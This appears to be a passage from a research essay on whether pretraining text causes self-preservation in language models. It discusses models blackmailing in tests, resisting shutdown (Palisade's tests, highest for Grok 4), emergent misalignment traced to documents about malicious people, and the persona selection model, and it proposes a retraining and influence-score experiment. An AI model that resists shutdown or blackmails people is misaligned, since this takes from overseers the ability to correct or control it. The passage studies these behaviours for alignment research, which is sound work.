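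Their case against the other two causes also has a weak point. They argue that reinforcement learning can't be the cause because the models' behaviour improved during it, but the runs they describe used environments chosen to teach harmlessness. Those runs can't show whether training a model to finish difficult tasks by any means also made it more willing to blackmail. OpenAI's experiment used that kind of training, and blackmail was the only conversational test on which it brought no improvement.

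Anthropic's stories worked better than Tice and colleagues', perhaps because of how they were written. The AI is often a side character in Tice's rewritten novels, whereas Anthropic's stories narrate the AI's thoughts and its reasons for acting well. Anthropic's models were also much more capable. Kutasov and colleagues are themselves unsure which features of the stories matter.

Others put less weight on pretraining. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "a minority influence" on how a model's values turn out and thinks the later stages matter much more. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that resistance to shutdown comes from particular training choices. It cites tests by the research group Palisade, in which the rate of resistance varied widely between companies' models and was highest for xAI's Grok 4. This conclusion is plausible because the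 companies probably pretrain on much of the same web text, but their pretraining mixtures also differ.

The relevant pretraining text may not be about AI either. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, an overview of this debate, OpenAI researchers traced emergent misalignment to documents about people such as war criminals and misogynists. This fits with one of the influential texts in Anthropic's study, which is about a man in the desert. A model may learn how a threatened or malicious character acts mostly from writing about people, because the web contains far more of it than writing about robots.

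The persona selection model, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises, combines the two views. It holds that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out one of them as the assistant and refines it. The character that refuses to be shut down would then come from stories, and post-training would determine whether it appears to users. The results from Tice, Baines and Kutasov and their colleagues are all compatible with this.

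### Combining retraining with influence scores

In their retraining experiment, Tice and colleagues removed about 46 billion tokens and measured the change over thousands of questions. Their result includes the full effect of that text on training, some of which influence scores can miss. But it can't show which of the removed documents mattered, or whether any particular answer depended on them. Grosse and colleagues' lists identify individual texts that influenced a particular answer, though only from a sample of the corpus.

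Tice and colleagues have released their models, data and questions, so outsiders can combine the two methods. A first step would be to give Anthropic's shutdown question to the model trained on ordinary web text and the one trained without text about AI, and compute how probable the refusal is in each, relative to a consenting answer of similar length. This needs only a few passes through each model. If writing about AI taught the refusal, its relative probability should be lower in the second model.

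The next step would be to compute influence scores for the same pair of answers on the ordinary model, and sort the top texts into fiction about AI, essays on AI risk and stories of human survival. Researchers could then retrain the model without each group in turn, and once without an equal amount of random text. The four runs would take about 80,000 GPU-hours, at 20,000 each. Adding texts late in training would take far less compute, and Tice and colleagues got some of their largest effects that way, but it can't show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on them.

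A model of 6.9 billion parameters may be too small for the influence part of this test, since it is close in size to the second-smallest model in Anthropic's study. If the top texts were Minecraft tips, the scores would be weak evidence about larger models, but the retraining runs would still show whether the stories had affected this one.
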